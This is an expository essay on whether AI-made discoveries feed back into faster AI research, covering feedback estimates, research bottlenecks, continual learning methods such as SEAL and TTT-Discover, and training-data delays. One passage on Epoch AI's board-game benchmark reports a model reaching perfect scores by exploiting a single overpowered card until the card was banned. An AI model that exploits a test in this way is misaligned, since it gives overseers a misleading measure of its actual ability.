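The answer doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, where few discoveries can be used this way. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. But the 1% saving in Gemini's training time came from the tiling rule, which doesn't change the mathematics of the multiplication.

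A later project, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), went further into pure mathematics. It studies how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices must grow as the matrices get larger. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote a program that searches for a tighter upper bound on that growth rate. Each version ran for about five hours on a single graphics chip, and the researchers checked the final bound in exact arithmetic. The search method was much the same as for the kernel, but the algorithms behind such bounds are faster only for matrices far too large for practical use, so the result won't make the next Gemini cheaper to train.

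People who expect compounding can reply that gains in mathematics may keep growing even if none of its theorems helps to prove another. If AI research produces a model that reasons better, that model will prove more theorems, even if it has never seen its predecessor's. Suppose the feedback coefficient in AI research is 1.2, so that successive generations add 3, 3.6 and 4.32 doublings of output there. If half of each gain carries over, mathematics gets 1.5, 1.8 and 2.16 doublings.

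This is a good reply to the claim that mathematics will see only one leap, but it doesn't show that mathematical discoveries compound. It makes progress in mathematics depend on the loop in AI research. If that loop has a coefficient well below 1, the leaps in mathematics will shrink too, unless more chips or human effort make up the difference. Mathematical results might still feed back into AI as training exercises, but the training would have to improve general research ability, not only skill at similar problems.

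The reply also depends on gains in AI research carrying over to other subjects. Some almost certainly do, since a faster kernel speeds up the model whether it is writing code or proving theorems. But a new set of programming exercises may improve programming and little else. The tests with a weaker Gemini suggest that better general models help with mathematical searches, but those were problems that a computer could score. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic scorer as AlphaEvolve's main limitation, and it is hard to see how such a scorer would recognise a promising new theory.

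Biology is a harder case for this reply. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research, where agents can quickly test a change and see the result, with biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine of them spent waiting for experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would shorten it by only a tenth. A better model could save much more time by choosing experiments well enough to need fewer, but it would still have to wait for the results of the rest.

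## The case that the feedback is real but weak

A third group agrees that AI discoveries help to build better AI, and that a laboratory can use many of them without waiting for publication, but still expects the feedback coefficient to stay well below 1. Naam bases this view on calculation, while Nathan Lambert and Arvind Narayanan base it on how people do research. They attribute the weak feedback to limited judgement, scarce computing power and the friction of large organisations rather than to losses in the literature.

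Suppose an agent finds a way to run experiments 20% faster. The laboratory can use it immediately, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, and every later experiment will benefit. But the extra experiments are less useful if the same few people have to choose and interpret them, so the speedup leads to only a small further gain.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that the idea of runaway self-improvement rests on three assumptions: models can keep building better models, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

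He did expect 2026 to feel like a huge step, because researchers were using AI to make many easy improvements at once. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so a fast year isn't evidence against his view.

One source of friction is that AI can automate only a narrow part of the research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. But a lower error doesn't always make the model more useful, and the best researchers are good at making many changes work together. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the training that follows pretraining, is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

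Lambert's April 2025 essay, *State of play of AI progress*, describes a case from Tülu 3, a model he worked on. A small set of synthetic examples about following instructions also made the model better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find. An agent working to raise the mathematics score would have had little reason to try it.

But more attempts give more chances of a lucky find, so an agent that tested thousands of small datasets on many benchmarks might find more of these effects than people do. In the comments on Interconnects, one reader asked whether much of research will eventually turn into tasks that are easy to check, which AI already does well. That would considerably weaken this limit on the feedback, but someone would still have to choose the checks, and Lambert complains that a good score doesn't guarantee a good model.

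### Adding more agents

Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that a laboratory can't use 10,000 agents effectively on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 to 400 worthwhile tasks for agents every day. Lambert expects AI models to have the same difficulty when they assign the tasks.

He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and N workers share it, then:

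speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

| Number of agents | Speed-up if 90% of the work can run in parallel | Speed-up if 99% can |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | just under 10 | 99 |

In the middle column, increasing the number of agents from 100 to 10,000 barely speeds up the work, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. Reducing that share to a hundredth helps far more.

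So it matters whether the remaining part is permanent or, as another of Lambert's readers asked, "just today's bottleneck". Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such bottlenecks "structural, not incidental". Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the question as open, and says that whether research takes off depends partly on how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. A model with better research judgement might shrink the part that has to happen in sequence, or get through it faster. Amdahl's law is therefore a good argument against relying on more copies of the same model, but a weaker one against relying on better models.

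### Computing power and who controls it

Experiments also need chips, and research competes for them with large training runs and with customers. Lambert's 2025 essay gives the example of Meta, which had 400,000 graphics chips and used only 16,000 to train Llama 3.

Research leaders decide who gets the chips, and Lambert expects this to remain a human and political decision however good the models become. Agents' improvements so far came from work costing less than $1 million a day. He doubts that a company would give agents billions of dollars' worth of computing power to use on their own, though he thinks this alone would slow progress only slightly.

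Eth and Davidson's reply about small experiments applies here. Turing Post reports Andrej Karpathy's view that the leading laboratories are probably already experimenting on smaller models, with researchers contributing ideas but doing as little of the work as possible. In September 2026, Turing Post also pointed out that cheaper programming makes some previously impractical experiments worth trying. This helps with any idea that works the same way in small and large models. If an idea works only at large scale, the laboratory still has to pay for a large run, and someone has to decide that it is worth the money.

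### Why delegating tasks doesn't automate research

In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research Claude did at different levels of autonomy. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded that people were reading far too much into it. He argued that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that automating every task still wouldn't automate the whole process.

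For example, a researcher might delegate an experiment to an agent and check the result. If the agent becomes reliable enough, the researcher can stop checking, and the task is automated. But someone still has to choose the experiment, notice when an odd result matters more than the expected one, and decide when to abandon the project. Narayanan calls this work between the tasks "interstitial". He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify precisely, and people to keep the rest.

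His main evidence comes from software engineering. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but he says these companies release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users remains unclear. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote Narayanan gave in July, suggests why. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the job would go only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other two-thirds may even be growing, since people have more code to understand and take responsibility for.

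Narayanan calls this precedent a default expectation rather than a guarantee. AI research could turn out differently if models learn to do the interstitial work too. He and his colleagues have found that agents lack judgement in open-ended research, but he leaves this finding out of his argument because later models may soon overcome the problem.

Narayanan also expects people to keep this work because they will choose to. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he says that people are unlikely to hand it over because of "unknown unknowns". He also thinks the human bottleneck is good, since it keeps people in control. But a company that is losing a race might remove that bottleneck. He seems to recognise this, because he suggests regulating fully closed self-improvement loops and said in his keynote that recursive self-improvement is achievable in the laboratory. This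 part of his case is therefore as much a recommendation as a forecast.

### The production-progress paradox

Narayanan also argues that speeding up individual researchers doesn't necessarily speed up research as a whole. Individual scientists have become more productive, while by most measures science overall has slowed down. He calls this the production-progress paradox. People can see their own output rising but can recognise progress only in retrospect, so they end up pursuing output.

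He thinks AI makes this worse because researchers who use the same or similar models converge on the same ideas. Suppose ten laboratories each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach independently has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%. If a shared model leads all ten to the same approach, the chance falls to 20%. Each laboratory is as likely to succeed as before, so none of them would notice a problem. Lambert similarly argues that agents inside one company tend to propose similar solutions because they are copies of similar models.

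Some evidence supports both halves of the paradox. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. This doesn't show that progress slowed, because a threefold rise in output could easily outweigh a 5% loss of variety. Scientists who adopt AI may also have been more productive to begin with.

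Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found that output per author on the preprint site arXiv had risen since November 2022, mostly because papers had more authors, but the papers didn't seem to contain more results. Abstracts in AI had also become more alike, which could be because researchers use the same models or because so many now write about language models. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026), which covers computer science from 1990 to 2025, suggests that major AI breakthroughs pull researchers towards the winning approach, which could happen without any shared AI tools.

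A laboratory can also try to reduce convergence by using several different models, or by telling each agent what the others have tried and asking for something else. Nobody knows how well this would work, but it looks easier than giving a model better judgement.

A more direct test comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence. Still, Narayanan would expect this combination of a large individual gain and a much smaller collective one.

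The same report is also awkward for Lambert because a doubling in the rate of improvement is progress, not just more output, at least as far as benchmarks can measure it. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR had little confidence in that last finding. Lambert predicted in 2025 that there would be no obvious acceleration. His 2026 essay, which describes a year or more of rapid progress followed by a slowdown, fits the report better.

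### What each position predicts for the next two generations

Suppose more chips and staff add 3 doublings of research output in every generation, on top of whatever the feedback adds. The numbers are again invented, with one coefficient for each position.

| Position | Coefficient | Doublings in this generation | In the next | In the one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single leap | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
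| Weak feedback | 0.2 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Self-feeding research | 1.2 | 3 | 6.6 | 10.9 |

The top two rows are so close that measuring the speed of progress would hardly help tell them apart. They differ more in what happens inside a laboratory. On the single-leap view, each new AI model's burst of discoveries should soon run out, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. Removing those discoveries from the next AI model's training data and code should also make almost no difference to how well it does research.

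If the feedback is real but weak, removing AI agents from research should do noticeable but limited harm. Agents should run most of the experiments within two generations while people still choose the directions, and adding more agents should help less and less. Lambert also doubts that AI will find the next fundamental advance, such as a way for models to keep learning after release. If an AI system found one without much human help, he would have been wrong about something important. In 2025 he suggested another sign, that companies would devote a growing share of their computing power to customers instead of research. This is weaker evidence, because a company might need the revenue to pay for more research.

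If AI-made research compounds, each generation of models should gain more than the last, even if chips and staff grow no faster than before. People should also do a smaller share of the work, including choosing what to study. Clark and OpenAI give dates in 2028 for fully automated research, but Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Two generations could therefore pass well before those dates, and finding people still in charge at that point wouldn't refute the forecasts.

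METR's estimate of a doubled pace doesn't yet favour either side. In the calculation above, a coefficient of 0.5 would eventually double the pace and hold it there, if generations kept arriving at the same interval. That feedback is stronger than Naam estimates but too weak to sustain itself. A coefficient of 1.2 would also roughly double the pace in the next generation, but then raise it to 3.6 times the original in the one after. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, so a later measurement would have to be more precise to distinguish the two cases.

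## Whether a model must be retrained to build on a new result

If a model can read last week's paper and build on it, its training cutoff matters little. But one premise of the single-leap view is that discoveries help a later model only once they are in its training data.

Models can clearly use a new lemma they read in context. The dispute is over how much more than a lemma they can take in this way.

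### A textbook for a new science

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model cannot master a new field of science just by reading about it. He imagines a field wildly different from anything in the model's training data, and asks whether the model could understand it, criticise it and build on it. His answer is "absolutely not", even if someone puts a giant textbook on the field into the model's context, as long as the weights stay the same.

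Byrnes thinks people often confuse two problems. One is losing track of information, such as the result of yesterday's experiment, and a longer context or a set of notes can help with that. The other is failing to build new knowledge, meaning new concepts and the ability to think with them. He thinks building such knowledge requires changing the model's weights, as happened when the game-playing program AlphaZero improved over a million games against itself. He doesn't think any set of notes would let a 15-year-old replace a 35-year-old expert, or that any context would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

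Byrnes's technical argument is about imitation. Suppose we train a language model's network to predict the moves of another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch. We then freeze the network's weights and ask it to keep improving as the other program would. The other program improves because an algorithm keeps changing its weights, and the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of those changes without changing its own. Byrnes thinks a frozen network might imitate a few steps of learning, but not millions. So a sealed data centre full of language models might match a group of human geniuses for a minute, but not for a century, in which the humans would invent new sciences.

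This argument supports Byrnes's conclusion about the data centre better than his conclusion about the textbook. The Breakout program has to discover how to play well, whereas a textbook explains concepts that others have already worked out, and learning them could take far fewer steps than inventing them. For the textbook, he relies on a separate claim, that a model can use concepts fluently only if nearly all of them appeared many times in its training data.

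One reader replied that reading might work well up to some limit. The reader suggested that a model could learn a little from its context, write training material containing what it learned, train on that, and repeat. Byrnes agreed that this would be a real learning system, but said the learning would come from the code that keeps retraining the model. He doubts that models could get useful new concepts into their own weights this way, though he declined to argue the point.

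Another reader asked about an agent that stores what it finds in a database. The database might eventually hold enough new knowledge to fill a thousand textbooks, but Byrnes still wouldn't count this as "real" continual learning. Whether research compounds depends less on that label than on whether the model can use the database to do better research.

### How well models learn from what they read

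*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something like Byrnes's thought experiment on a smaller scale. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Some described an invented country's laws or a new programming language, while others altered real facts or drew on obscure and recent sources. Ten leading models then attempted 1,899 tasks that depended on this material.

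The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks where they had to work out laws from data or reason about a simulated environment. Many failures came from ignoring something in the context. Length was not the main obstacle, because inputs averaged only about 10,000 tokens and the longest was 65,000.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every item on a checklist. The average checklist has about 17 items. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each item independently, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. So a model with a low score may still have understood most of the material, although a single mistake can also ruin a proof.

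In a separate check, a model given the tasks without the context solved fewer than 1% of them, so reading the context did give the models knowledge they could use. Dou and colleagues didn't train a model on the same material, so their results don't show that training on it would work better than reading it. Models much stronger than GPT-5.1 have also appeared since.

### Hunches that don't fit in the notes

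The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* that a model can't easily form new hunches from an experiment it has just run. He thinks scientific insights often begin as hunches that a scientist forms while studying the data and can't put into words. Models also have knowledge they can't put into words. When Lee gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay he had never published, it correctly named him as the author but couldn't give a specific reason. But a model acquires nearly all such knowledge in training.

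Any hunch the model does form may soon disappear. When an agent works on a long project, its context fills up, and the software around it deletes or summarises the older material. The agent continues from the summary and from files it has written. Lee compares this to an office that gets a different temporary worker every week, each of whom writes careful notes for the next. Such an arrangement might work for a receptionist, but not for a job that takes months to learn. As an intern at Google in 2010, Lee needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database.

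Lee concedes that the comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because a model can read in seconds what takes a person hours. An agent can therefore leave very detailed notes and go through hundreds of handovers in the time a person needs for one. He still expects people to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, replied that developers can also occasionally retrain the model on everything its agents have accumulated, which could reveal connections that no single session noticed. The reader doubted that human learning is fundamentally different from this combination of notes and retraining. But retraining can't recover a hunch that never made it into the notes unless the developer has kept the raw observations behind it.

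Another reader pointed out that scientists have a similar problem. A paper often leaves out the tricks that made an experiment work, and a laboratory that wants to repeat the experiment may have to fly someone in to demonstrate it. Human science has compounded despite these losses, so Lee's argument shows that notes lose something important, but not that they lose nearly everything.

### What search and notes can do

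The usual way to give a model new knowledge without training is retrieval. A program stores documents in a database, finds the ones that match the current question and puts them into the model's context. A chatbot does this when it searches the web. An agent's notes work much the same way, except that the agent writes the documents itself.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests how much an agent can learn through notes. The agent plays an obscure and complicated board game ten times, and only the better of its last two scores, each out of 21 objectives, counts. Its weights never change, and once the software has compressed its context, it can keep specific information only in its notes. Epoch also runs the test with only two playthroughs and measures learning as the difference between the two results.

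In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence of learning. Around that time, extra practice didn't improve scores and sometimes even lowered them. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other leading models achieved two or three more.

An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. According to Epoch, more capable models write better notes and learn more. The poor results in July therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on what a model with frozen weights can learn. But the game doesn't really test Lee's claim about hunches, because an expert's approach to it can be written down. Epoch's strategy guide recommends a deck and lists the steps to a high score. GPT-6 Astra got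 perfect scores in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, a trick that fits in a single line of notes. Epoch has since banned the card.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* covers more practical work, such as fixing a series of problems in one codebase. It compares a system that carries its experience from task to task with the same system starting afresh each time. All 12 systems compared did better on average when they kept their experience. On a scale where 1 is a reference ceiling, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.24 when it kept earlier work in its context and 0.18 when it used a notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 0.19 and 0.16 respectively.

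These differences fit Lee's view that notes lose something, but they are small and not all in the same direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the notepad, and GPT-5.4 gained 0.22 with Mem0, a dedicated memory system. None of these systems changed a model's weights, so the test can't show how much training would have added.

### Why models don't simply keep training

A developer could let a model update its weights whenever it learns something, but a neural network stores its knowledge across the same weights, so new training can overwrite what it already knew. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and it still affects large language models. Continual learning is the attempt to keep adding knowledge without this loss.

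Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old training data with the new, or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill. Google has also tried new designs. Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, and Nested Learning lets some parts of a network change faster than others.

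Experts disagree about how close this is to working. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Lambert thinks researchers don't need to solve the problem, because larger systems with better access to context will eventually appear to learn the way humans do.

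### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to turn what it reads into training material for itself. Their method, SEAL, has four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several versions of a list of its implications.
2. For each version, a program trains a copy of the model on the passage and the list, using LoRA.
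3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the original model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

The table shows how many questions a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered correctly without the passage in its prompt. The right-hand column shows the results after the model was trained on 200 passages in a single run.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
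|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before step 4 | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and a list by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. If the same is true in pretraining, the next model may learn little from a single paper, though restating the paper's findings in many ways could help a lot. But the experiment used a small model and a brief training run, so the result may not carry over.

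For facts like these, a model still does better reading the text than training on it. Zweiger and colleagues chose the passages partly because the model could fully understand them in context. Even after the best training, it could answer at most half the questions from memory.

On a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule, training a model worked better than giving it examples to read. A model with a billion parameters solved none of the puzzles from the few examples in its context. After it was trained with SEAL to choose its own training exercises and settings, 72.5% of its attempts to retrain itself led to a correct answer. However, there were only eight test puzzles, and the comparison favoured training because the researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right training.

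Little of this knowledge accumulated. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that each update in the main tests changed a clone of the model. The original got better at writing study notes but didn't build up knowledge of the passages. When Zweiger and colleagues updated one model repeatedly, its scores on earlier passages fell gradually but didn't collapse.

SEAL also needs questions with known answers to test which notes work. For a new discovery, someone would have to write these questions, or the model would have to write its own, as Zweiger and colleagues suggest. In the MIT News article *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger said that models' inability to update themselves is a key barrier to meaningful scientific research, but that fully deployed self-adapting models are "still far off".

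A November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues goes further and describes a model that adjusts its own weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) thinks the paper could come to be seen as a turning point. In the test he describes, the model repaired a broken version of itself. This is impressive, but the model restored a lost ability rather than learning something new.

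### TTT-Discover: training on a single problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model while it worked on a research problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs a problem whose solutions can be scored numerically, such as by the running time of a program. In each of 50 rounds, it picks eight promising earlier solutions and has the model make 64 attempts to improve each one. It then scores all 512 attempts, saves the results for later rounds and adjusts the model's weights using LoRA.

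Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average score. TTT-Discover gives much more weight to the best attempts, because one excellent solution is worth more here than many decent ones.

A run with the open model gpt-oss-120b costs about $500. The method improved the best known bound on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced the AlphaFold code that Cunningham and Shetty cite as an example of AI executing known ideas better than people. On another mathematical problem, it fell just short of AlphaEvolve's record.

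Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used the AlphaFold task to compare context and weights directly. They ran the method with and without earlier solutions in the context, and with and without training. The table gives the running time of the best program in microseconds, so lower is better. The best human-written program took 1,371 microseconds.

| | Without earlier solutions | With earlier solutions |
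|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reading earlier solutions cut the running time by 61% with the model's weights frozen, while training alone cut it by less than 2%. Adding training to reading cut it by a further 42%, and only this combination beat the best human. The kind of training also mattered, since reading plus ordinary reinforcement learning gave a running time of 1,986, hardly better than reading alone.

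This is evidence that a model can build on recent results without retraining, and that retraining can take it considerably further. But the evidence comes from one programming task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

At the end of a run, the method returns the best solution it has found. The model is trained only to find that solution and doesn't have to be good at other problems. A later project therefore receives a piece of code or a mathematical construction, which its model can read in context. Anything else the first model learned is lost unless someone keeps its weights and finds a use for them.

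TTT-Discover also can't yet handle problems where an answer is either right or wrong, as with most proofs. AlphaProof gets around this by generating easier versions of a problem and training on those first.

*AlphaEvolve*-style searches and SEAL measure success differently, which makes it hard to compare reading with training in general. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proposes a common measure based on how well a model predicts text. Let D be a new document, Q some text that depends on it, and ℓ the model's prediction error. The gain from reading D is then:

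ℓ(D) + ℓ(Q) − ℓ(D followed by Q)

Suppose a model's prediction error is 500 on D alone, 100 on Q alone and 560 on the two together. Reading D has then reduced the error on Q from 100 to 60. Researchers can next train the model on D, remove D from the context and measure how much the error on Q falls. Comparing the results for a new theorem and a new theory could show whether the theory depends more on training than the theorem does.

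### Which discoveries can pass through context

A model can easily use a new lemma without being retrained, because a lemma is usually short and uses concepts the model already knows. A code change is even easier to use, since it can help a model that never reads it.

Models should also pick up new uses of known methods fairly well by reading about them. A model that reads the unit distance proof, for example, already knows algebraic number theory and has to learn only that it works on this kind of problem.

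It is more doubtful that a model could use a new way of seeing a field without being retrained. Such a view may involve dozens of unfamiliar concepts that make sense only together, and a researcher has to use them to choose what to study as well as to answer questions. CL-bench suggests that models in early 2026 often made mistakes with much smaller amounts of new material. It doesn't show whether today's models could cope with Byrnes's textbook.

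Long chains of discoveries are also difficult, even if each discovery is simple. About half of CL-bench's tasks depend on earlier ones, but no context has more than 12 tasks. TTT-Discover runs for 50 rounds, but all of them improve the same piece of code. Neither resembles decades of mathematics in which each result builds on the last.

If a model uses each new result correctly 95% of the time, an argument that depends on 20 of them will be entirely right only 36% of the time. If a proof checker catches every mistake and the model gets one more independent try at each step, the chance that the whole argument is right rises to 95%. So formal proof could make arguments that build on many new results practical in mathematics. It would help less if the model had misunderstood a concept, because the model would probably make the same mistake again.

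This creates a tension within the single-leap view. If AI discoveries mostly recombine known methods, they are the easiest for a model to use from its context, so they don't require retraining. Discoveries built on new concepts may require it, but then AI is doing more than recombining known methods. Retraining will help with those discoveries only if it teaches the model the new concepts, and SEAL's results with unedited passages suggest that this will depend on how a person or model first rewrites the discoveries.

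## Whether results must pass through human writing before models can train on them

Some discoveries may help a later model only if it trains on them. On the single-leap view, they reach the training data slowly and much is lost along the way, because people must first check, understand and explain them. The delay is usually closer to months than years, and a laboratory can skip the literature by training on its own models' output. But the laboratory still needs a way to tell good output from bad, and many fields have no automatic way to do this.

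### The delay in months

The table compares training cutoffs with release dates for six models from 2026 and counts the gap from the end of the cutoff month. The last column adds three months for writing up a result and putting it online. The three months are illustrative, since some results go online almost immediately and others take much longer.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Months between them | Total with a three-month write-up |
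|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | August 2026 | 4 to 5 | 7 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February 2026 | 13 | 16 |

The shortest gap comes from Anthropic's specifications page, *Claude Opus 5*, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the June date for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists its launch as 8 September. The longest gap comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), because the Gemini 3 family's training text stopped more than a year earlier.

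Just missing a training cutoff can also delay a result. The Claude models' cutoffs fell in August 2025 and in January, May and June 2026, so the wait for the next one was between one and five months. A new release doesn't always have a later cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

In the quickest case, a result goes online just before Opus 5's cutoff, and about two months later customers can use a model trained on it. If a result takes three months to write up, then waits five months for the next cutoff and five more for the release, the whole process takes 13 months. The developer's own researchers may get the model sooner.

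The stated cutoff dates are somewhat optimistic. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on dated events and looks for the point at which their accuracy drops. It found more than one partial cutoff in several models. On the project's leaderboard, PELCRA's *LLMLagBench*, developers' stated dates often differ from the measured ones by months or even years. One reason, according to Ai2 (2025), is that even a recent copy of the web contains many outdated pages. People also keep writing about a result for years, so the training text may contain little about anything from the last few months before the cutoff.

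Anthropic partly allows for this, saying that Opus 4.6 trained on data up to August 2025 but has reliable knowledge only up to May 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) warns that in some subjects the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, about 18 months before its release. A new lemma published in one of those gaps could easily be missing from the model's knowledge.

Even 18 months would only lengthen the time between generations and leave the feedback coefficient unchanged. The losses matter more for the single-leap view.

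### What the literature leaves out

A published proof usually contains only the attempt that worked. Suppose a model fails 999 times before it proves a lemma. The paper reports only the success, but the laboratory's logs hold all thousand attempts and may show where each failure went wrong. OpenAI released its model's internal reasoning for only ten of the problems it solved. Other companies can train on the published proofs, but only OpenAI can train on the unreleased reasoning. The premise that results must pass through human writing before models can train on them therefore fits competitors much better than the company that made the discovery.

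In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that much of what AI researchers know is implicit, including a sense of which experiments are worth running and how to coordinate dozens of research projects. Little of this will appear in the literature or in a model's logs.

People may also be doing less of their thinking in public. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cite a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. It found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and internal documents. If so, it is missing from the public archive,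 but AI companies may still have some of it. Anthropic lists user data among the training sources for Opus 5.5.

A result that does reach the training text may appear there only once, alongside thousands of pages about standard theorems. In the SEAL experiments, a small model learned almost nothing from training on a passage alone, but noticeably more when it also trained on a list of the passage's implications.

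A developer can therefore make up for some of this rarity by having a model explain each new theorem in many ways, write exercises on it and use it in other proofs, without waiting for textbook authors. But any error in the original may spread through the new material, so the developer has to check the theorem first.

### How a model's output becomes training material

The simplest method is filtering, which adds a model's attempt to the training text only if it passes a check. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. For mathematics, it may be a comparison with a known answer or computer verification of a formal proof.

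Filtering can produce training material that is better than the model's average work. If a model solves a tenth of the problems it tries, a perfect check would remove the 90% of its answers that are wrong and leave only correct ones. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

Reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and scores it 1 or 0. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with others at the same problem.

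If two out of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. The successes beat the average by 0.75, and the failures fall below it by 0.25. Apart from a rescaling step, the software adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these differences, towards the successes and away from the failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the process as a single loop of data generation and training, and nobody has to write a paper between the two steps.

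Developers already use models' output heavily in training. Anthropic (2026) says its Claude 5.5 models trained partly on synthetic data from other models. According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and some guesses put data generation at around 20% of their computing power. These figures don't separate new discoveries from practice on problems that people have already solved.

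A developer can also improve a model quickly without any newer text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* appeared in July 2026, and Google built Gemini 3.7 Flash on top of it a month later. Both have a March 2026 cutoff, but scores rose from 48.6% to 65.3% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, and from 5.4% to 14.9% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of general agent skills. Google DeepMind mentions "algorithmic improvements" but doesn't say whether AI-made data or discoveries contributed, so this case doesn't show that an earlier model's findings caused the gains.

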